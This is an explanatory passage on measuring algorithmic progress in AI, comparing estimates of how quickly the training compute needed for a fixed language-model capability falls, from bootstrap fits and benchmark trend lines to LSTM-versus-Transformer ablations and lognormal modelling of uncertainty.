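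Ho and colleagues used the *bootstrap* to get an interval for the halving time. They drew a new set of models at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then refitted the equation and recalculated the halving time. They did this 100 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Several models from one paper usually share most of their software, so treating them as separate evidence would make the interval too narrow. The main analysis therefore uses at most three models per paper. The choice of equation also matters, so Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions. They left out one model at a time, fitted each version to the rest and predicted that model's loss. Their preferred version predicts almost as well as the best one and has two fewer parameters.

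The bootstrap shows how much the answer depends on which models happened to be in the sample. It doesn't show how much the answer depends on decisions made before the fit. The appendices report some of those, and converting the halving times to annual factors makes the differences easier to see:

| Version of the analysis | Halving time, months (95% interval) | Annual factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
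| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Similarity within each paper modelled explicitly | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 2.8× (1.8× to 18×) |
| Repeated passes through the text counted, models with unknown passes dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 11× (1.5× to 380×) |
| Repeated passes counted, unknown numbers set to one | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 2.5× (1.6× to 5.7×) |
| Results of the ten best equations combined | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |

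Most central estimates stay near 3× a year. The exception comes from an analysis that excludes about 90 models, a large share of the data, because their number of passes over the training data is unknown. The slow end of the interval is stable at about 1.5× to 1.8× a year, but the fast end ranges from 6× to several hundred. With only 100 refits, the fast end depends on the two or three most extreme results. A later recalculation from Epoch AI, using updated data, keeps the central estimate at 3× but widens the interval to 1.5× to 64×.

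All these versions assume a constant rate. Ho and colleagues tested this assumption by allowing the rate to change once, at the start of a chosen year. The rate was always somewhat higher after the change, but the difference was large only when the chosen year was 2017. They had too little data to detect moderate changes. If progress sped up after 2023, their estimate would be too low for current use.

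The long-run total also deserves caution because it is an extrapolation. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a compute saving of about 22,000×, but no pair of models in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000×. Hardly anyone in 2014 trained a language model with enormous amounts of compute. The total also assumes that each improvement reduces compute by the same factor at every scale.

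The test texts can also exaggerate progress. Researchers have found that adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training dataset, while keeping its size fixed, cut one model's *perplexity* (the exponential of the loss) on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of software progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so it would take more than three years of progress to match the effect of this one change. They expect such changes in training text to have affected only a few models in their sample, mainly around the time of GPT-2.

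### Putting every benchmark on one scale

A recent model's loss on Wikipedia is a poor measure of how well it solves mathematics problems or writes programs. Benchmarks measure these skills better, but each is useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets a longer record by combining 38 benchmarks. It places the capability $C$ of each of 179 models and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale. It chooses the values that best reproduce 1,324 actual scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, in its strongest setting, is at 2.65.

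The next step relates capability to training compute $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

The slope $k$ is how much capability a developer gains from more compute with the same software, and $b$ is the quality of the software. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed to reach the old capability falls by a factor of $\exp(\Delta b/k)$.

To estimate $k$, the authors needed models that differ in compute but not in software. They found three suitable families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average slope is 0.168. Using that slope, they calculated $b$ for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among those that set new records for capability, with known distilled models excluded. The annual factor is therefore

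$$\exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 5.9,$$

or about 6×. In plainer terms, ten times the compute adds 0.39 to a model's capability, and a year of better software adds 0.297. A year of software is thus worth 0.77 orders of magnitude of compute.

### Dividing by an uncertain slope

Twelve models are not many, and an error in the slope has a lopsided effect. If the yearly gain is held at 0.297, the factor changes like this:

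| Slope $k$ | Annual factor | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.252 (50% higher) | 3.3× | 0.51 |
| 0.210 (25% higher) | 4.1× | 0.61 |
| 0.168 | 5.9× | 0.77 |
| 0.126 (25% lower) | 11× | 1.02 |
| 0.084 (50% lower) | 34× | 1.54 |

A slope that is 50% too high lowers the estimate by a factor of 1.8, while a slope that is 50% too low raises it by a factor of almost 6. Dividing by $k$ stretches the end of the interval with faster progress, and taking the exponential stretches it further. Because of the division, the interval is lopsided even on a log scale, and it has no upper limit if a slope of zero is consistent with the data. Ho and colleagues also divide a yearly gain by a small, uncertain exponent, so their estimates have long tails toward fast progress.

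The table understates the problem, because the yearly gain of 0.297 also depends on the slope $k$. If record-setting models gain $c$ in capability each year while the logarithm of their compute grows by $f$, the part left for software is $\Delta b = c - kf$. With a lower slope, compute accounts for less of the improvement, so $\Delta b$ rises while the slope it is divided by falls.

Across the three model families, a smaller slope gives a faster estimated rate of progress. Llama 2's slope of 0.20 gives 4× a year, with a 95% interval from 1× to 10×. Llama's slope of 0.18 gives 5× (2× to 10×), and Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 gives 20× (7× to 50×). The full range of 1× to 50× spans these three intervals. The authors are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

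They also fitted capability against compute alone for all the models with known compute, which gives a slope of 0.22 and a software rate of only 2.7× a year (1.1× to 6.5×). This slope is probably too high, because later models had better software as well as more compute, and it includes the gains from both. Adding the release date to the equation to account for better software raises the estimate to 20× a year (7× to 40×), but date and compute are closely correlated, so the data contain little information for separating their effects. The larger sample narrows the interval around either estimate but doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

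The estimated rate also depends on which models a researcher tracks over time. The central rate from the family slopes is 6× for the models with the highest capability and 9×, with a range from 3× to 40×, for those with the best software for their date. A laboratory can set a capability record with mediocre software by using a very large amount of compute, so tracking the models with the best software is the better way to estimate how little compute a skilled developer could use to train a model.

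### Lines through the most efficient models

The simplest way to measure catch-up progress is to fix a score, list the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through their compute over time. This doesn't require the slope $k$. Ho and colleagues did this for three reference models and got halving times of 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months, or declines of 4.1×, 3.3× and 1.7× a year. They preferred their equation because the halving time varied so much with the reference model.

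*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the method to ten narrow ranges of capability. The annual factors run from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. The ranges overlap, so the ten estimates are not independent. The two highest, 300× and 400×, come from neighbouring ranges that share most of their width.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, made this method his main analysis in December 2025. He took Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, corrected a few, and combined them with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score from 5 to 60, in steps of five, he fitted a line to the record-setting models, using only those whose compute was known with reasonable confidence:

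| Score reached | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× |
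| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 5.7× |

The median is 16× a year. Scher also calculated a weighted mean in orders of magnitude, giving no weight to the top three scores and slightly less weight to the bottom two than to the rest. That comes to 1.76 orders of magnitude, or 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

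The mean depends heavily on the line for a score of 45. Without it, the same weights give 25×. That line covers less than seven months, during which the compute needed falls by a factor of about 330. The 30,000× annual figure assumes the fall continued at the same speed for a full year. The line begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with an estimated tenth of the compute, and Scher agrees that a week of software progress did not produce that saving. The median is much less sensitive to such cases and is the better summary.

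### What the lines leave out

A commenter on Scher's analysis argued that the results came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models whose developers are widely thought to have made up for weak software with extra compute. When Scher repeated the calculation without them, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter accepted that the original claim was wrong but noted that this was still a considerable drop from removing only two models.

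Mistakes in the compute estimates distort the results more. The method always picks the model with the lowest estimate, and some estimates are low only because they are wrong. As developers release more models, the chance grows that at least one has such an error, so the line can fall without any progress. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates around 200× because of a few faulty entries. When he later included models with poorly known compute, some of the lines implied falls by factors of billions a year.

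Missing data can make a line too steep in another way. GPT-4 is the first model on the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models had almost certainly reached some of these scores earlier. Those models are absent because only their developers know how much compute was used to train them. OpenAI's o1 is missing for the same reason, though it probably reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did and with less compute. When a line starts with a model that used more compute than necessary, later models look more efficient by comparison.

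The benchmarks favour recent models. Besides the tuning towards popular tests already described, test questions may leak into the training data. The index also includes tasks in which a model uses other software, which almost nobody was training models to do in 2023. Scher accepts these limitations but thinks it reasonable to judge models by the work people currently want from them. Judging them this way is a weakness when forecasting a fixed capability, because the test should be one that the original developer could also have tried to pass.

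Training for reasoning complicates the estimate, because reasoning models replace some training compute with inference compute. Scher checks his rate with two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train and outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier and took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, or about 46× a year. But the newer model generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one. At the prices Scher considers most realistic, running the index cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

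The saving in training compute therefore came with an 11-fold rise in the cost of using the model. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic misuse, because even the higher cost is small for someone with a dangerous goal. The commenter replied that the running cost does matter for ordinary economic uses. If the definition of a fixed capability includes a limit on inference compute, part of the 16× does not count.

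After weighing these problems and other studies, Scher estimates 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The commenter thinks Scher's method overstates catch-up progress but agrees that 3× is too low. They then made dated predictions for the same model and score, which differ by less than a factor of two.

### Prices for running a model

*The Price of Progress* provides a check that doesn't use estimates of training compute. It finds that the price of achieving a given benchmark result fell by 5× to 10× a year for the most capable models, or 3× a year after adjustments.

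The price has to cover the whole test, because newer models often use many more tokens to complete the same task, as the two Qwen models did. Prices per token therefore fall faster than the price of the whole test. Scher used prices per token and found a median fall of 37× a year.

The 3× matches the headline figure from Ho and colleagues but doesn't independently confirm it, because it measures the compute needed to run a model, while theirs measures the compute needed to train one. The two can change by very different amounts, mainly because of distillation. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT took about a thirtieth of BERT's compute to train but had only 40% fewer parameters. The compute needed to run a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so DistilBERT still needed about 60% as much compute to run as BERT.

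A developer can cut the price of using a capability by first training a large model and then a small one, which raises total spending on training. Reasoning models can do the reverse, reaching a given score with less training compute but more inference compute. Falling inference prices are good evidence that software is improving quickly, but they give only a rough indication of how much less compute a newcomer needs to train an equally capable model.

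### When laboratories differ

The equation used by Ho and colleagues assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, so that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. This is untrue, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the error doesn't necessarily average out.

The problem arises if a laboratory's software affects how much compute or data it uses. If laboratories with better software also collect larger datasets, their models perform well for both reasons, but the equation includes only dataset size and the date. The fit then attributes some of the software's effect to dataset size, so it overestimates the exponent $\beta$ and underestimates the software rate, which has $\beta$ in its denominator. If laboratories with weaker software instead use more data to keep up, the fit underestimates $\beta$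 and overestimates the software rate.

Whitfill sees plausible reasons for either pattern. Skilled data engineers may also know more about algorithms, which would link good software to large datasets. But a company with a clear lead in software may not need a large dataset to stay ahead of its competitors.

Whitfill ran a simulation to see how large the error could be, using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues and a true growth rate of 45% a year in the efficiency of data use. The method returned 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These are continuous growth rates, so a true annual factor of 1.6× appeared as 1.2× or 2.5×. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much he let the laboratories differ.

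He also compares the fitted data exponent with results from experiments in which researchers trained models of different sizes with the same software. The experiments found an exponent of about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gives 0.04. If the experimental value is also right for their models, they overstated the rate of software progress by a factor of about nine.

That factor of nine applies to the growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the annual factor. For an annual factor of 2.7, the growth rate is 0.99. Dividing this by nine gives 0.11, or about 1.1× a year, and lengthens the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. Dividing the annual factor itself by nine would give 0.3, which would mean that the compute requirement had been rising.

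Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there is good reason to doubt the full factor of nine. The experimental exponent describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove, while the equation fitted by Ho and colleagues has no separate term for the part that always remains. If the removable part is a tenth of the total, an exponent of 0.37 for that part looks like 0.037 for the whole. The yearly gain would shrink in the same proportion, so the ratio of the gain to the exponent, and with it the software rate, could still be about right. Ho and colleagues tested a version with the extra term and got similar exponents, but the fitted value of that term was almost zero, so the test nearly repeated the original analysis.

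The objection to the equal-software assumption is stronger than this particular number, and it applies to any estimate based on models whose developers chose their own compute. The three Llama families avoid part of the problem, since the models within a family share their software. They also provide weak evidence about the direction of the error. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the fit to all models that includes the release date implies a slope of about 0.12, below the family average of 0.168. This gap would arise if laboratories with weaker software used more compute, and the 20× from that fit would then be too high. The evidence is weak because the Llama 3.1 family alone also has a slope of 0.12. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers set the compute and the software themselves, although retraining old designs has its own difficulties.

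### The estimates side by side

Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's post on software progress, is also an author of both the 2024 study and the benchmark-combining one. His best guess of 10× a year is higher than his 2024 result mainly because it covers all of training, including *post-training*. This later training turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and reasons. The 2024 study excludes gains from post-training, and the newer studies capture them only partly because developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. Ho cites an analysis in which early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the training compute to match earlier scores in science and mathematics. That was a single jump, and he knows of no reliable trend for post-training.

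Ho also gives reasons to doubt a rate as high as 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply about a millionfold gain in efficiency, yet the two designs look fairly similar. Better data may account for much of the gap. Ho gets a lower rate, 2× to 5× a year, by directly comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train and scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. He also lists another statistical estimate, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, of 3× a year with a 95% interval from 2× to 40×.

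The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because several share authors, most rely on the same database of training compute, and Ho's judgement draws on the others. Anyone pooling them should not treat them as independent. The ranges below also cover different kinds of uncertainty. A 95% interval from a fitted equation covers chance variation in the sample, a spread across scores shows how inconsistent the lines are, and a personal 80% interval is meant to account for every source of error.

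The records are strong evidence that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls over time. A reasonable central estimate is about 3× a year for pre-training alone. For matching earlier models' benchmark scores, counting all training, the estimate is closer to 10× a year, though some of that gain comes from distillation, training towards the tests and longer reasoning when the model is used.

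| Source | What the estimate measures | Period | Annual factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet | 2012 to 2019 | 1.7× | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for image classification | Decade to 2022 | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, preferred equation | Pre-training compute for a fixed loss | 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
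| Ho and colleagues, ten equations | Pre-training compute for a fixed loss | 2012 to 2023 | 2.9× | 1.6× to 256× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Llama slopes | Training compute for a fixed capability, without known distilled models | 2023 to 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× (across families) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fit with release date | Training compute for a fixed capability | 2023 to 2025 | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
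| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct lines | Least training compute within a capability range | 2023 to 2025 | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× (across ranges) |
| Scher, direct lines | Least training compute to reach a score | 2023 to 2025 | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | 2× to 30,000× (across scores) |
| Scher, overall judgement | Catch-up progress, including post-training | 2023 to 2026 | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
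| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running a model, net of hardware | To 2025 | 3× | None quoted |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, judgement | All training compute for a fixed capability | Rate as of 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

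## Does the saving depend on how large the model is?

Ho and colleagues and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* both assume that better software cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Records of past models are a poor test of this assumption because methods and budgets changed together. A better test is to train old and new designs at several sizes and compare them.

### Putting the old parts back

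Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small model of modern design, reversed its improvements one at a time (*ablation*), and recorded how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss after each reversal. They trained all the models on the same collection of web text, so the results don't include gains from better data.

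The modern design was a *Transformer*, the kind of network behind today's language models. It lets each word draw directly on all the words before it. Most of the reversals concerned details of this design, and most of the savings were small. Changing the schedule that sets the size of each training step made a difference of less than 5%. Moving a step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range cut the compute needed by a factor of almost 1.9, and a newer *optimiser* (the rule that adjusts the parameters) cut it by a factor of about 1.7.

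The largest change was to replace the Transformer with an *LSTM*, the standard design for language before 2017, which reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Together, all the improvements from the LSTM to the modern Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separately measured savings gives 21.7, which is too high because improvements often eliminate some of the same wasted compute.

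### A gap that widens

Gundlach and colleagues then trained each design at a range of sizes. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The largest model was about a fiftieth the size of GPT-2.

As compute increased, loss fell at nearly the same rate for the modern Transformer and a "retro" version with four of its details reversed, so those four improvements save about the same factor of compute at every size tested. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly. To reach a loss of 5.3, a Transformer needs about 10^15 FLOP and an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much. To reach a loss of 4.4, a Transformer needs about 3 × 10^16 FLOP and an LSTM needs 29 times as much.

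These two figures come from a revised version of the study. Epoch AI and others quote the first version's figures, 6.3× and 26×. Both versions rely on lines fitted to the results. An LSTM would need almost 10^18 FLOP to reach the lower loss, which seems to be more than any LSTM in the experiments used, so the second figure already involves some extrapolation.

The larger estimates come from extending the lines much further. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers saved 77× at the compute levels of 2017 and 352× at those of 2023. Such figures are sensitive to small changes in the measured points. As a rough calculation, a power law through the first version's two points, 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16, gives a saving of about 14,000× at 10^23. The revised points give about 9,000×. The two points are only a factor of 30 apart in compute, and 10^23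 is more than three million times the compute of the second. If the second point's revised saving of 29× were 20% lower, the extrapolated saving would be 2,700×; if it were 20% higher, 24,000×.

### The saving when the slopes differ

The widening gap follows from the shape of the scaling laws. Let $\ell$ be the part of the loss that more compute can remove. With the old method, $\ell = aC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is training compute and $\alpha$ is the slope of the line on a graph with logarithmic axes. With the new method, $\ell = a'C'^{-\alpha'}$. The two methods perform equally well when

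$$a'C'^{-\alpha'} = aC^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C' = \left(\frac{a'}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha'} C^{\alpha/\alpha'}.$$

The reduction factor is the old compute divided by the new:

$$r(C) = \frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/\alpha'} C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}.$$

If the slopes are equal, the exponent of $C$ is zero, so the saving is the same at every scale. If the new method has a steeper slope ($\alpha' > \alpha$), the saving grows with the starting compute. At small budgets it can fall below 1, so a method that helps large models may harm small ones.

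The formula uses the old method's compute, whereas the figures of 9,000× and 14,000× above use the new method's. Extrapolation from the revised points implies that a Transformer trained with 10^23 FLOP would match an LSTM trained with about 9 × 10^26, a saving of 9,000×. But a Transformer would need about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP to match an LSTM trained with 10^23, a saving of 730×. A fixed-capability forecast starts from the compute the old method needed, so the smaller figure is the relevant one.

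### Five totals from one study

The second scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues identify comes from dividing compute better between model size and training text. In 2020, a study led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers who trained the Chinchilla model found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues used a formula to calculate the saving, which is close to zero at 10^19 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7× at 10^23. They assume that developers followed the 2020 recommendation until the new one appeared, though for many models nobody outside the company knows whether this is true.

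The two versions of the study give several totals for all progress since the LSTM. They differ mainly in the amount of compute:

| Version | Training compute | LSTM to Transformer | Better balance of model and text | Other gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10^15 FLOP | 6.3× | Not counted | 9.6× | 60× |
| First | 10^18 FLOP | Not given | Not given | Not given | 155× |
| First | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (2023) | 725× | 3.7× | 2.6× | 6,930× |
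| First | About 2 × 10^23 FLOP (2025) | 846× | Nearly 10× | 2.5× | 21,400× |
| Revised | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (2023) | 352× | 3.7× | 2.6× | 3,360× |

The totals also differ a little in what they include. In the top row, the 6.3× already includes the small design improvements, and the other gains include estimates from earlier research for better data (3×) and a better way of splitting text into tokens (1.6×). The other totals leave out these last two gains. All of them include about 2× for *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token.

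The revision alone halved the total for 2023. The 8-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found compounds to about 22,000×, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. The revised total covers 3.5 of these, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the revised total.

The yearly rate also depends on how many years the total saving is spread over. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) spreads the 155× saving at 10^18 FLOP over the eight years from 2017 to 2025, which gives about 1.9× a year, or a doubling of efficiency every 13 months. Gundlach spreads the same 155× over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58× a year. Either starting date is defensible, since LSTMs were available in 2012 and Transformers arrived in 2017.

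### Old ideas on larger budgets

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses a thought experiment to show how this affects measured rates. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and invent nothing else for seven years, and the efficiency gain from the switch is ten times larger at 2025 training budgets than at 2018 budgets. A researcher who compares each year's largest models with LSTMs will find a further tenfold gain in efficiency over those seven years, or about 1.4× a year, although the methods have not changed.

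The measured rate therefore depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of identically designed mixture-of-experts Transformers, trained on budgets that grow at the historical rate of about 4× a year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year, but they are always 2× more efficient than ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

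The main method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can't show whether the saving depends on model size, because it assumes a fixed slope between capability and compute. Testing that assumption would require models from many dates, trained with very different amounts of compute, and few such models exist.

For a fixed capability, the effect is reversed. Successive savings shrink because each new improvement applies to a smaller training run than the last. As an invented example, suppose a capability takes 10^25 FLOP and an improvement saves 10× at that scale, with the saving growing as $C^{0.2}$, where $C$ is training compute. This cuts the requirement to 10^24 FLOP. A second improvement with the same dependence on compute then saves 6.3×, a third 4.4× and a fourth 3.3×. Together they save about 900×, whereas four constant savings of 10× would give 10,000×. No number of these improvements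 could save more than 100,000× in total, because each one saves nothing at 10^20 FLOP.

With frontier budgets growing 4× a year, the saving from the first improvement would rise by about a third every year without any further invention. A rate estimated from the frontier is likely to include some of this growth, so a forecaster who applies it to a fixed capability will overestimate the fall in compute.

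Trend lines drawn through the most efficient models at a given score are less prone to this error, because the score stays fixed as compute budgets grow. But they start with models that were near the frontier at the time, where scale-dependent savings are largest. They also cover too short a period to show whether the compute needed falls more slowly as it gets smaller.

Some savings are larger on small budgets, which would help a fixed-capability forecast. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training text improved small runs, but the benefit shrank as compute grew, until not filtering at all worked best.

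### A race to train the same small model

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, also tracks software progress at small scale. Contestants try to train a model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on a server with eight H100s. The model may use at most about 124 million parameters per token, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. All contestants train on the same text, and every record comes with its code and training curve.

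Gundlach analysed the record-setting entries and found that efficiency had improved by a factor of about 30, almost all of it from using fewer FLOP. Faster code, better use of the chips and smaller number formats contributed a factor of only about 1.1, probably because the starting program was already highly optimised. He used AI models to estimate the FLOP and to label each entry by type of improvement, and he checked only a sample of the labels.

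He estimates progress at 1.6× a year by spreading the 30× over the seven years from 2019, although the contest had been running for only about two. He counts from 2019 because the starting design was essentially GPT-2 and contestants could use ideas that other researchers had published since. Counting from 2024 would give around 5× a year. The longer period seems better for estimating how fast the field finds improvements, but it assumes that the contest made up for five years of missed progress and added little beyond that.

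The result is very close to the 1.58× a year from the retraining experiments at 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach calls the match suspicious. Much of the 1.58× comes from replacing LSTMs, but the speedrun began with a Transformer. From 2019 to 2023, the period both calculations cover, the gain is 2.85× in the experiments and 6.77× at the speedrun rate. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some innovations and that contestants tuned their programs to the contest.

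Contestants also found tricks that work only at one model size, such as a particular training step size. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, expects that some of the innovations won't carry over to larger models. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring, because gains were similar in a separate contest for a model of about 350 million parameters and in a test with 1.5 billion, though slightly larger for the smaller models. All of these models are tiny by current standards. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale.

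### Adding the data back

The speedrun fixes the training text, and most of the totals from the retraining experiments also leave out gains from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) varied both the model design and the training text. It used a public model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations from scratch with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so it scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

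At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed 12× over the six years and better model designs cut it 3.7×, which multiply to 44×. But when the researchers compared the 2019 design and text directly with the 2025 design and text, the gain was 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over the period. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, and adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. That doesn't mean the compute savings multiply, so a forecaster should use the figure from the direct comparison.

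This rate is well below the 3× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, and scale is one possible reason. Some improvements in the newer designs keep very large training runs stable or help with long documents, neither of which matters much at 10^19 FLOP. But the gains from better data may be smaller for large models. A small model can absorb only a little text, so the quality of that text matters more than it does for a large model, which can learn from a much bigger and messier collection. The total saving at frontier scale could therefore be higher or lower than 15×.

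### How much weight the experiments can bear

The case for scale dependence rests mainly on one comparison between very small LSTMs and Transformers. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and nobody has put comparable work into LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap or even change its slope. The slopes might also change at larger scales. Epoch AI considers extending the lines by five orders of magnitude a very bold extrapolation, and would like to see the experiments repeated with much more compute.

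It is also uncertain which innovations depend on scale. The totals assume a constant 2× saving from mixture of experts, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the saving grows with compute. One puts it at 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the revised 2023 total from 3,360× to about 12,000×, much closer to the 22,000× from the historical trend.

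None of these experiments includes post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning probably saves more at larger scale, because a model has to solve some problems correctly before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured how this saving changes with compute, and doing so would be difficult because reasoning training comes after several other stages that each affect the result.

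Larger budgets alone also don't easily explain recent progress. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little. If most gains came from using old ideas at larger scale, progress should have slowed. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation, though that could also change the slope.

Past scale dependence also does not settle what the next improvements will be like. Forethought describes two ways it could affect a forecast of progress at constant compute. It means the past rate of invention was slower than it appeared, which is a reason to expect slower progress. But larger budgets may also let people find methods they could not have noticed on smaller ones, so a forecast based on past progress is less reliable and could be too high or too low.

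For a capability that now takes 10^25 FLOP, the small-scale rate of about 1.6× a year is too low for a central estimate. Even after a hundredfold reduction, the training run would use 10^23 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as the largest run in these experiments, and post-training would add further savings. The small-scale rate is a plausible slow case, in which the requirement falls about 4× in three years, compared with 27× at 3× a year. This case deserves more weight as the requirement falls closer to the scale of the experiments.

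## How are uncertain factors multiplied into one distribution?

A dollar forecast multiplies an uncertain software factor by an uncertain hardware factor. If the factors are independent, multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range that is too wide, because the factors are seldom both low or both high. The correct calculation takes a few lines if each factor is *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve.

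### Why a lognormal?

The usual argument is that progress consists of many small gains that multiply. Suppose developers try 24 independent ideas in a year. Each idea has an even chance of working, and each success cuts the compute requirement by a factor of 1.2. On average 12 ideas work, and 12 successes cut the requirement by $1.2^{12}$, or 8.9×. About 85% of the time, between 9 and 15 ideas work, and the reduction is between 5.2× and 15.4×. Each end of that range differs from 8.9× by a factor of 1.73.

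The logarithm of the total reduction is a sum of 24 small independent terms. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is close to normal, so the total reduction is close to lognormal.

This argument justifies less than it seems to, because if every idea is worth less than the forecaster thinks, the errors don't average out, however many ideas there are. The 24 ideas give a spread of about ×/÷1.7 (multiply or divide by 1.7), whereas Epoch AI's judgement for software, 10× a year with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, has a spread of ×/÷5. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the underlying rate.

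A lognormal is a practical choice for this kind of ignorance. A reduction factor can't be negative, and its interval is often symmetric in ratio terms. A lognormal has both properties. A normal distribution with a median of 10 and a 90th percentile of 50 would put a 37% probability on negative factors.

### When one innovation dominates

The central limit theorem needs many contributions, none much larger than the rest. Software progress may not be like that, since two innovations account for most of the estimated gain from LSTMs to modern Transformers.

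Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ordinary improvements cut the compute needed by 3× in a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 4.5×, and that a breakthrough has a one-in-five chance of multiplying that gain by ten. The outcomes form two clusters, one near 3× and one near 30×, and the 80% interval runs from 2.1× to 30×. A lognormal fitted to the ends of that interval has a median of 7.9×, but the true median is 3.3×. The fitted curve also puts a 26% probability on results between 6× and 12×, where the true probability is about 1%. A forecaster who expects a single large jump should model it separately.

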